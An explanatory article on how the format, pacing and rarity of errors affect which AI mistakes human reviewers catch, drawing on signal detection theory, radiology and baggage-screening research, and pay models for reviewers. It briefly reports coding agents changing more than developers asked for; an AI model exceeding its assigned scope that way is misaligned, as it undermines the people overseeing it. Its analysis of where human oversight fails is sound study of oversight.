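# How the format of what human reviewers see changes which AI errors they catch

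## Reviewing AI output and counting what is missed

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. The reviewer looks at a draft, a medical summary, a change to a program or a request for permission, and either accepts it or reports an error. Which errors reviewers miss depends partly on the format of the material, including whether it is text, an image, a diagram or a log, how fast it arrives, and how it is laid out on the screen. It also depends on how many errors there are to find. Psychologists studied these questions with X-rays, luggage scans and misspelled words for decades before people began checking AI-written text.

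A typical case comes from software development, where a developer gives a job to a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on its own. The agent repeatedly stops to ask for permission to run a command, and the developer approves or rejects each request. Most of the requests are fine. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. An approval is therefore weak evidence that anybody judged the action to be right. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that they also approve actions out of habit, fatigue and the need to keep moving.

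Many deployed AI systems still depend on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warned that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself improve outcomes. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports one clear improvement, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But errors were common in those notes, and the effect of review is harder to judge when errors are rare.

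### One thousand outputs

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and reports 63 errors. Fourteen of the reports are right, and the other 49 are about correct outputs.

| | Reviewer reports an error | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 14 (catches) | 6 (misses) | 20 |
| Output is right | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

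A target is what the reviewer is looking for, in this case an AI mistake. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. If 20 of 1,000 items do, prevalence is 2%. The catch rate is the share of targets that the reviewer reports, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer doesn't. If the reviewer reports 14 of the 20 targets, the catch rate is 70% and the miss rate is 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of target-free items that the reviewer wrongly reports. If the reviewer wrongly reports 49 of the 980 target-free items, the false alarm rate is 5%.

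Add up the correct decisions and the reviewer scores 945 out of 1,000, an accuracy of 94.5%. Someone who approves everything unread scores 98%.

This makes accuracy a poor measure of review. At 2% prevalence, almost all of the score comes from outputs that were already correct, and accuracy counts a false alarm the same as a miss. The working reviewer cut the number of wrong outputs that get through from 20 to 6 but also sent back 49 good ones, which is 3.5 false alarms per catch. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile when letting an error through does more than 3.5 times as much harm as sending back a good output. That is obviously true of a command that deletes a database, but probably not of a clumsy sentence in a draft.

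A prevalence of 2% is realistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, cites findings that clinical summaries written by language models had invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%.

In real work, the six bad outputs that the reviewer approved are the hardest to count, because nothing distinguishes them from the 931 good ones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the same problem in radiology, where a patient whose disease the radiologist missed may leave the clinic and the researcher never learns of it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had this problem with code in *Habituation at the Gate*. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked AI agents' code changes, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in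 the later ones, while comments became fewer. They lean towards explaining this by slackening attention, but they had no direct measure of code quality over the seven months, and a good reviewer would also have approved more if the agents had improved. Such data can't provide a miss rate. To get one, someone has to recheck approved items or mix in seeded items, whose right answer is known beforehand.

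Even after 1,000 reviewed outputs, the counts are too small to estimate the miss rate precisely. Six misses out of 20 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 15% to about 52%.

### Sensitivity and criterion

One reviewer may catch more errors than another because they have better judgment, or just because they are more willing to flag items. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, separates the two. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell items with an error from items without one. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before reporting an error.

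*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives an example in which two people look at a set of faces, half of which they have seen before. The first person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell old faces from new, is equal, but the second person says yes more readily. This makes the first person's memory look better, because the first is right 84% of the time overall and the second 74%.

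The calculation assumes that every item makes an impression of some strength on the reviewer. Impressions from items with and without a target form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer says yes to anything above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the curves, and $c$ is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them:

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

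$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\,]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Both people in the face example have a $d'$ of about 2, but their criteria are 0 and about −1. The reviewer of the 1,000 outputs has a $d'$ of 2.17 and a $c$ of 0.56, so this reviewer needs fairly strong evidence before flagging an output. If the reviewer lowered $c$ to 0 with no gain in skill, they would catch about 17 of the 20 errors and raise about 136 false alarms. Fewer errors would get through, but accuracy would drop to 86%.

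An interface can shift reviewers' criterion without a detectable change in their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a yes-or-no recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked alone, a shift that reduces misses but increases false alarms. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same criterion as people with no AI. Each participant made only 20 judgments, so the study could easily have failed to detect a modest difference in sensitivity. Participants were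 also looking for a theme among words rather than AI mistakes, so the direction of the shift may not be the same when people check AI output for errors.

Here, "sensitivity" always means the ability to tell the two kinds of item apart. In medicine, as Wolfe points out, it usually means the catch rate, which rises even when a reader only becomes more willing to report.

### Format and prevalence

Format covers modality, pacing and layout. Modality is the form in which content reaches the reviewer, such as text, speech, a flat image, a stack of images, video or a diagram. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers. One of them has the agent draw a diagram of how data flows through a large code change, then checks that the main parts connect properly. A missing connection may be easy to see in such a diagram,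 but a wrong number in the code that one of the boxes represents will not appear in it.

Pacing covers who or what sets the time per item and how long a session lasts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of the 15 production agent systems it surveyed ask users to approve single commands or calls. Others ask users to approve a whole plan at once. Per-command prompts require a decision each time the agent reaches a new command, whereas reviewers can read a plan at their own pace before deciding.

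Layout is how the material is arranged, ordered, grouped and marked. A label alone can affect how people review. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, 12 participants (37.5%) changed what they looked for when a label attributed the code to a language model. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic but untidy code, while those who trusted it less expected logic errors.

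Changing the display format does not change prevalence, the share of outputs that are wrong. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, 20 are still wrong when the outputs are shown as diagrams, at a slower pace, or with half the lines in red. Prevalence changes when the AI improves or when a filter removes some outputs before the reviewer sees them. It matters because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

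The prevalence of errors among the items reviewers see can still differ from the prevalence in the AI's output. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) distinguishes prevalence in production data from the prevalence people experience while labelling, which an organisation can alter by choosing which items with known answers to include. Prevalence also depends on what counts as one item. If 2% of an agent's steps are wrong and the errors are independent, about 18% of ten-step plans contain at least one wrong step. A company that switches from approving steps to approving plans therefore changes both the pacing of review and the prevalence of errors, and would have trouble telling which one changed its miss rate.

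### Three ways to miss an error

A reviewer can fail to look at an error, look at it without recognising it, or recognise it and still not report it. The distinction comes from radiology, where researchers call these search, recognition and decision errors. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine told them apart by recording the eye movements of radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules, small spots that may be cancer. They classed a missed nodule as a search error if the radiologist's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of it, a recognition error if the gaze stayed there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

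The boundary between the last two is imprecise. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in images with several targets, criticises the use of a single time limit to separate them, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Classifying misses this way still matters in practice, because showing readers which areas they skipped can help only with search errors. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* stresses that not looking is only one reason for a miss.

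The mix of error types also changes with the format. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors are the most common kind when radiologists look for lung cancer on flat chest X-rays, but they made up a relatively small share of errors in a study of CT scans, which readers scroll through slice by slice. In a simulated flight through the colon, search errors almost disappeared and most misses were recognition errors.

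The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed have habits that make each kind of failure more likely. One reads the agent's plan but does not check the intermediate steps line by line, and so does not see errors there. Others skim logs and summaries, where they can easily look at a mistake without recognising it. Another usually has to trust the model when it uses an unfamiliar library. This is close to a decision error, because the developer knows they cannot vouch for the output and accepts it anyway. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not count the errors that developers missed, so there are no proportions to compare with those for the X-rays.

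### What screening and proofreading can stand in for

Radiologists and baggage screeners both look through long runs of items, nearly all harmless, for rare but important targets. Wolfe notes that in North American breast screening there are three or four cancers for every 1,000 women. Researchers study the two jobs together because the tasks are so similar and because ordinary volunteers can do a simplified version in a laboratory. Using volunteers is important because presenting 40 targets at 2% prevalence takes 2,000 images, far more than a busy radiologist will read for an experiment. Proofreading adds targets made of text, the form that much AI output takes, and researchers can score planted typing errors as easily as planted knives.

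AI errors are often harder to score, and nobody can fill in the table without knowing which outputs are wrong. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 51% had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for, and 41% often met over-engineered solutions, but reviewers may disagree about whether a working but bloated program is an error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI and includes unfair outputs among the targets, about which reasonable reviewers will disagree even more. Wolfe finds it surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious, but a biopsy can often settle the matter later, and unfairness has no equivalent test.

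AI output may also be written to persuade, and an AI's answer often includes reasons to accept it. People checking for tumours or hidden weapons do not face such arguments, though baggage screening is the closer comparison because smugglers hide things on purpose. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an American appeal in which neither the filing lawyer nor the trial court had caught citations to non-existent cases, and the trial court's order relied on them.

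The analogy is weakest for omissions. The three kinds of failure do not fit omissions well, because there is no spot on the page for a reviewer to look at or skip. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, contrasts a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up, with a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. Nothing in the draft points to the missing case, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. *For the record* describes the same difficulty with clinical notes. In the clinical summaries that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, omissions were more than twice as common as inventions.

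*From Process to Evidence* argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents, because each is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a fixed set. That seems too strong for a stream of documents. A hospital can estimate how often its summaries leave something out by redoing a random sample of them from the patients' records. But the objection holds for a lawyer reviewing a single brief, because an error rate measured on other briefs does not show whether this one omits a relevant case.

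## Theory of why rarity and format change what is caught

Signal detection theory predicts that a reviewer who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible should miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, even if the reviewer is neither tired nor careless. Psychologists have two other explanations for missing rare targets, which are that people stop looking too soon and that their attention declines over a long session. An interface that makes people look for longer would help if they are stopping too soon, but might do nothing if they have a strict criterion, meaning that they need strong evidence before they flag an error.

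### The ideal criterion

Let $x$ be the strength of the impression that an item makes on the reviewer, in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two bell curves. Impressions from target-free items then centre on $-d'/2$, and impressions from items with a target centre on $+d'/2$. The likelihood ratio is the height of the target curve at $x$ divided by the height of the other curve. If it is 5, an item with a target is five times as likely to produce that impression as an item without one. For two curves of equal width it simplifies to:

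$$\frac{e^{-(x-d'/2)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+d'/2)^2/2}} = e^{d'x}$$

The reviewer also has to consider how common targets are. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratio by the prior odds of a target, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the prevalence. Reporting is the better choice when the resulting odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. In other words, the reviewer should report when

$$e^{d'x} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

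Taking logarithms and dividing by $d'$ gives the ideal criterion:

$$c_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{1-p}{p} + \ln\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right]$$

Michael Landy, a psychologist at New York University, derives the same rule in a chapter that is also called *Signal Detection Theory*. The miss rate is the part of the target curve below the criterion, $\Phi(c-d'/2)$, and the false alarm rate is the part of the other curve above it, $\Phi(-c-d'/2)$. Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For an ideal reviewer with a $d'$ of 2, the results are:

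| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Ideal criterion | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 | −0.01 | 16% | 16% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. In 1,000 items at 1% prevalence, a reviewer who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad catches about one of the ten targets and raises fewer than one false alarm on average. If the reviewer considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, they catch about eight targets but raise roughly 160 false alarms.

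The reviewer of the 1,000 AI outputs had a $d'$ of 2.17 and a criterion of 0.56, at 2% prevalence. That criterion is ideal if a miss does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the two did equal harm, an ideal reviewer with the same skill would catch only about 5 of the 20 errors and judge 98.3% of the outputs correctly, compared with 98% for approving everything unread.

According to Landy, real observers usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. At 1% prevalence, with misses and false alarms equally bad, a reviewer who moved it only half as far as the ideal would miss 56% of targets instead of 90%. Baggage screeners and radiologists have reasons to move it both ways, since targets are rare but misses can be terrible. In the formula the two effects add, so making a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm cancels a prevalence of 1%. But Landy cites experiments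 in which the effects did not add this way, so an employer can't count on cancelling the effect of rarity by telling reviewers how bad a miss would be.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer knows the prevalence. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people used much stricter criteria for reporting targets when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even broaden a category as its members become rare, and so become more likely to classify an item as a member. Reviewers of AI output often get no such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the shift for them. Publication bias may also exaggerate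 it, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

### Stopping too soon

The calculation treats a whole item as a single impression, which suits a short answer better than a 40-page draft. Reviewers judge a long draft passage by passage until they reach their quitting threshold, the point at which they stop searching and declare the draft clear. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that rarity affects both decisions, so that people demand more evidence before calling any one object a target and also give up sooner. In their data, the criterion and the time spent on target-free displays changed with prevalence, while sensitivity and the time taken to find a target did not. They concluded that one overall criterion could not explain the results.

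Early quitting can look like a change in judgment. Suppose a reviewer who reads whole drafts catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of clean drafts. The reviewer then starts stopping 60% of the way through, but judges each passage they read as before. If errors are equally likely anywhere, the catch rate falls to 48% and the false alarm rate to about 6%. By the usual formulas, $d'$ drops from 2.1 to 1.5 and $c$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the reviewer seems to have become less skilled and more reluctant to flag errors. Asking this person to flag more passages would not help much, since the catch rate cannot rise above 60% while they leave the rest unread.

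People could learn when to stop searching from feedback on the targets they missed, but in real work they seldom get it. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, argued that people instead rely on how long it usually takes to find a target, and found that quick finds led to earlier quitting. *How did I miss that?*, a study that mixed easy and hard targets, found that people missed a relatively high proportion of the hard ones, which is consistent with their basing when to stop on the easy ones. A reviewer of AI output who mostly catches broken formatting within seconds may therefore learn to stop too early to find a wrong figure. Longer output could make this worse. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes stopping as a tradeoff between saving time and risking a miss, and notes that crowded displays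 can lead people to give up before they find the target.

The two-threshold account, in which everyone who stops without finding a target answers "absent", doesn't fit all the evidence. In *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, Peltier and Becker (2017) point to the many false alarms people make when targets are common, and examine whether people sometimes guess "present" after an unsuccessful search. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that most drafts contain a mistake might send a draft back without having found one.

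Another difficulty is that people miss rare targets even when they have no way to end the search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, had people watch for a letter among shapes drifting continuously across a screen, and the effect of rarity was about as large as with still displays. They suggest that rarity raises an activation threshold, which is how much an object must stand out or resemble the target before the visual system selects it for a closer look. This would explain why people miss rare targets without stopping early. But the effect of rarity was only about five percentage points, so a difference between moving and still displays could have gone undetected. Without eye tracking, the study also could not rule out that people had stopped searching while the shapes were still drifting.

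### Attention over a long session

Vigilance research is mostly about people watching for brief, occasional signals. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount Norman Mackworth's 1948 report that watchers detected fewer signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

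Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. In the 1960s Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became less willing to report a signal while their sensitivity held steady, but J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Raja Parasuraman later offered a way to reconcile the results. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard, as when they listen for a tone slightly louder than usual. It did not fall when everything they needed for the judgment was present at once, as when they listen for a tone within a burst of noise. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found that sensitivity fell in a much wider range of tasks.

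Some of those losses of sensitivity may not be real. *Beyond detection rate* explains that a loss of sensitivity should raise the false alarm rate and a stricter criterion should lower it, but a drop is hard to detect when the rate starts near zero. Suppose a reviewer with a constant $d'$ of 3.5 adopts a stricter criterion, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 64%. If the reviewer sees 100 clean outputs an hour, an hour before the change and an hour after it will probably both have no false alarms. A common correction counts zero false alarms as half of one, which here gives a rate of 0.5%. With that correction, measured $d'$ falls from 3.4 to 2.9, even though the reviewer's ability to tell good outputs from bad hasn't changed.

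Lapses cause a similar problem. Someone who looks away or daydreams for a minute reports nothing, so both catches and false alarms fall. Klein and Feltmate conclude that lapses can look like a loss of sensitivity, but that it would go too far to say sensitivity never declines. They also describe an explanation that connects vigilance with prevalence, in which watchers begin by expecting too many targets and report less readily as they learn how rare targets are. If so, part of the decline over a session is the low-prevalence effect appearing gradually.

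Much AI output stays on the screen, unlike the signals in these experiments. Wolfe draws the same contrast between vigilance tasks, where the signal is brief, and medical screening, where the image remains until the reader moves on. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline over time when signals persist. The classic results therefore apply better to someone watching an agent's actions scroll past than to someone reading a finished report.

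### What a change of format should do

A minimum viewing time would help tell the explanations apart. If reviewers miss rare errors because they stop early, keeping each item open longer should help them catch many of those errors, provided the reviewers keep looking. If they miss errors because they apply a strict criterion for flagging one, the extra time should help only if it gives them better evidence. If their attention is declining, misses should become more frequent late in the session, and breaks should help even when the time per item stays the same.

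Layout can raise sensitivity, for example by putting a source next to the claim that depends on it. The ideal-criterion formula predicts a larger gain when errors are rare, assuming misses and false alarms are equally bad. Raising $d'$ from 2 to 3 lowers the ideal miss rate from 16% to 7% when half of the items contain errors, and from 90% to 51% when 1% do. A side-by-side view also means the reviewer doesn't have to remember the source while checking the claim, which by Parasuraman's analysis should help keep sensitivity from falling when reviewers work fast.

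Splitting a long draft into sections that each need approval should make reviewers less likely to stop checking early. But most sections will have no errors, so a smaller share of the reviewer's decisions will involve one, which should make the reviewer need more evidence before flagging an error. Theory alone doesn't predict which effect is larger.

Changing the modality, for example by showing code as a diagram, gives the reviewer different evidence, so it may raise sensitivity to one kind of error and lower it for another. Modality can also change who controls the pace. Readers can skip ahead or leave a page when they like, but a recording runs at its own speed and each word is gone once spoken. Reviewers of speech and video should therefore have less opportunity to quit early, but they should be more likely to miss an error if their attention lapses for a few seconds. The difference between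 sight and hearing may matter less in itself, because Parasuraman found that it did not explain where sensitivity fell.

The explanations also predict different patterns in a reviewer's results:

| Explanation | False alarms | Time on clear items | Misses when the reviewer cannot stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | Fall | Little change, or somewhat shorter | Remain |
| Earlier quitting | Fall, as the reviewer inspects less | Shorter | Largely disappear |
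| Higher activation threshold | Fall or stay level | Shorter, if the reviewer can stop | Remain |
| Sensitivity loss during a session | Rise, if the criterion stays put | No clear prediction | Remain, and grow with time |
| Lapses | Fall | No clear prediction | Remain, in clusters |

No single column is enough to identify the cause. For example, shorter times on clear items fit early quitting, but people who expect no target may also dismiss each object faster. Eye tracking helps separate the causes. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier study at 10% prevalence in which people had never looked at 76% of the targets they missed, which points to quitting or selection more than to the criterion. But among the radiologists who searched chest X-rays for nodules, only about 30% of errors were of that kind, so the balance of causes differs a good deal between tasks.

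### Paying for careful review

How long reviewers look also depends on what they gain by looking. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argued in 2025 that getting people to keep reviewing carefully becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

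In this model an employer pays a worker to check AI outputs, a share $p$ of which are wrong. The worker chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot see and which costs the worker $k(e)$. The worker corrects a wrong output with probability $q(e)$, so the final output is right with probability $1-p(1-q(e))$. If the employer pays $R$ for each correct output, the worker chooses the effort that maximises

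$$R\,[1-p(1-q(e))]-k(e)$$

At the best choice, a little more effort earns exactly as much as it costs:

$$R\,p\,q'(e)=k'(e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{k'(e)}{p\,q'(e)}$$

Effort earns the worker something only when the AI was wrong, so if $p$ halves, $R$ has to double to keep effort the same. Suppose, for example, that $q(e)=e$ and $k(e)=e^2/2$. A catch rate of 70% then requires pay of 7 per correct output when 10% of the AI's outputs are wrong, and 70 when 1% are. The effort costs the worker about 0.25 in both cases. Nearly all of the pay is for outputs that were already correct. The benefit of review shrinks as errors become rarer, because there are fewer to catch.

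The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarising Bastani and Cachon's work, says a rational organisation may respond by limiting its use of advanced AI, accepting occasional failures without review, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

The steep rise in pay depends on several assumptions, including that pay cannot be negative. At a 1% error rate, fining the worker 70 for each missed error would give the same incentive, but the expected fine would be only 0.21 per output. A wage of about 0.46 per output would cover both the expected fine and the effort. However, few employers could impose a fine about 150 times the wage for checking one output.

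Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for a correct output, the cost of sustaining effort still grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. However, their general bound grows much more slowly than $1/p$. For a worker who values each extra unit of money equally, it grows with $\log(1/p)$, which triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while $1/p$ grows a hundredfold.

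The model also assumes that the worker cares only about pay and effort and knows the AI's error rate. Real reviewers may have professional pride, and most have to guess the error rate. Many also have a personal stake, like a developer who will have to work with the agent's code. In the simple case, someone who loses $L$ from each error that gets through will choose an effort of $L$ times $p$, as long as that is below 1. Effort therefore falls as errors become rarer, even without an employer. This is reasonable unless the remaining errors are more harmful or someone else bears the loss.

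Reviewers' effort may not adjust smoothly either. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a related theoretical model on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that could look up individual lines of a company's financial statement. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as errors became more common, but in almost every review it checked either everything or nothing. It switched at about the error rate where checking became worthwhile. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but if people behaved this way, a small improvement in the AI they review could end careful checking all at once.

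Bastani and Cachon's pay problem is also less severe when reviewers can tell where the AI is likely to fail. If the overall error rate is 1% but all the errors fall within an identifiable tenth of the outputs, the rate within that tenth is 10%, and the employer needs to pay for review only there. A better format helps by reducing the effort of checking. In the simple case, an interface that halves that effort also halves the necessary pay, but the saving disappears the next time the error rate halves.

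Yin and colleagues instead propose paying workers a bonus for each seeded error they correct. The employer seeds errors by deliberately making the AI's answer wrong on a known share of items. If 5% of items are seeded, a bonus of 14 sustains the 70% catch rate at an expected cost of 0.49 per item, whatever the AI's own error rate. Spot checks on ordinary outputs do not have this effect, because nearly all of those outputs are already correct. The seeded errors must look like the AI's real ones, because workers who can tell them apart can collect the bonus and neglect everything else.

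## Experiments on rare targets

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, *Nature*, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on rare targets. Volunteers looked for tools in displays of objects somewhat like X-rays of luggage, answered yes or no for each display, and then learned whether they were right. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They tended to answer faster on the displays leading up to a miss and more slowly after it, so the researchers proposed that a long run of correct "no" answers leads people to give up before they have had time to find a tool.

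In 2007, Wolfe, Horowitz and four colleagues repeated the test with volunteers who looked for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 20% of the weapons when half of the bags held one, and 46% when 2% did. In one experiment, people received a "speeding ticket" for answering too fast. They slowed down, but their miss rates stayed relatively high, which is partly why the researchers called low prevalence a "stubborn source of errors".

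Many other laboratories have since found the same pattern. For their meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues screened 782 articles that cite the 2005 paper. They found that larger drops in prevalence produce larger shifts toward a stricter criterion. But most of the experiments set prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. There is therefore much less evidence about the prevalence reviewers would face if an AI system made one serious mistake in several thousand outputs.

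### Noticing a target too late

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people in these experiments often saw the target but had already pressed the "no" key. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among 3 to 18 non-overlapping objects, such as toys, fruit and birds, on a white background. Half of the participants could reverse their last answer by pressing the escape key during the next display. Nobody received feedback, but all participants were told before every 200 displays whether prevalence would be high, medium or low.

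| Prevalence | Misses, no corrections allowed | Misses before corrections | Misses after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, people who could go back and change an answer caught nearly two-thirds of the tools they had first missed. Of all corrections, 94% reversed a miss. People who could not go back seemed to realise they had made a mistake, because they answered the display after a miss about 0.16 seconds more slowly than the one before it, even though they had not been told they were wrong.

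Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not influence the error rate when people can correct themselves, but their study was too small to establish this. After corrections, people still missed 10% of the rare tools and 4% of the common ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten people per group and only 20 rare tools per person, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

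Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They too let people correct their answers, but they used baggage images much like those of 2007, and people still missed targets more often when they were rare. The displays may explain why the two results differ. A hammer beside a toy duck on a white background is obvious to anyone who looks at it, so a person who misses it has often just answered too soon. In an X-ray of a packed bag, objects overlap and a knife seen edge-on may not look like a knife, so someone who never recognised it has no reason to press the escape key.

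In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert tested whether haste explains these errors by putting a target in 98% of simulated bags. If people err because they rush their most common answer, they should have said "yes" faster than usual and raised more false alarms as a result. False alarms did rise, but "yes" answers were no faster than usual, and "no" answers became much slower. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 bags, and people's criterion for calling something a target shifted with it. Haste may still cause some misses when targets are rare, but it cannot explain this shift in criterion.

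Researchers can also study haste by controlling the pace themselves. Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, compared ordinary search with tasks that show images in rapid succession, so that people cannot hurry through them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, cite that work to argue that slips of the hand do not explain the low-prevalence effect in general.

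The dispute matters for review interfaces because an undo button is easy to add. A developer approving an agent's commands every few seconds may realise, just after pressing the key, that the last one will delete the wrong folder. An undo button would help if the interface delayed the command for a moment, but it would not help with a subtle calculation error that the developer read and believed. The result also may not extend to slower reviews. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display on average. Baggage screeners take about three to five seconds per bag, but radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty responding explains many misses at that pace.

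### Rare kinds of target among common ones

The experiments so far varied how often any target appeared, but a reviewer of AI output faces many kinds of error at once, some common and others very rare. Testing such a mix in a laboratory would take an enormous number of trials, so Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, used records from the smartphone game Airport Scanner, in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags.

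The researchers examined 78 of the game's hundreds of forbidden items. Thirty were what they called ultra-rare, each appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), a release from Duke University, puts the sample at 20 million searches, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* puts it at about 200 million trials.

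An item's detection rate was logarithmically related to its frequency, so a drop in frequency from 1% to 0.1% lowered detection by about as many percentage points as a drop from 10% to 1%. The logarithm of frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection rates between items. Players therefore seemed to respond to how often they met each item, even among items that were all uncommon.

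Half of the searches contained some forbidden item. As Medical Xpress reports, Mitroff took this to mean that the players' trouble was not a general lack of vigilance or a habit of answering "no", since they found plenty of targets but missed the rare ones. For AI review, this is the most worrying result in the section, because reviewers may miss rare errors even when errors overall are common. Half of an AI system's drafts could contain a fault, mostly clumsy wording, and a reviewer who catches nearly all of those could still overlook the one draft in a thousand with a wrong drug dose. Radiology is similar. About 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, according to Mitroff and Biggs, but one sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

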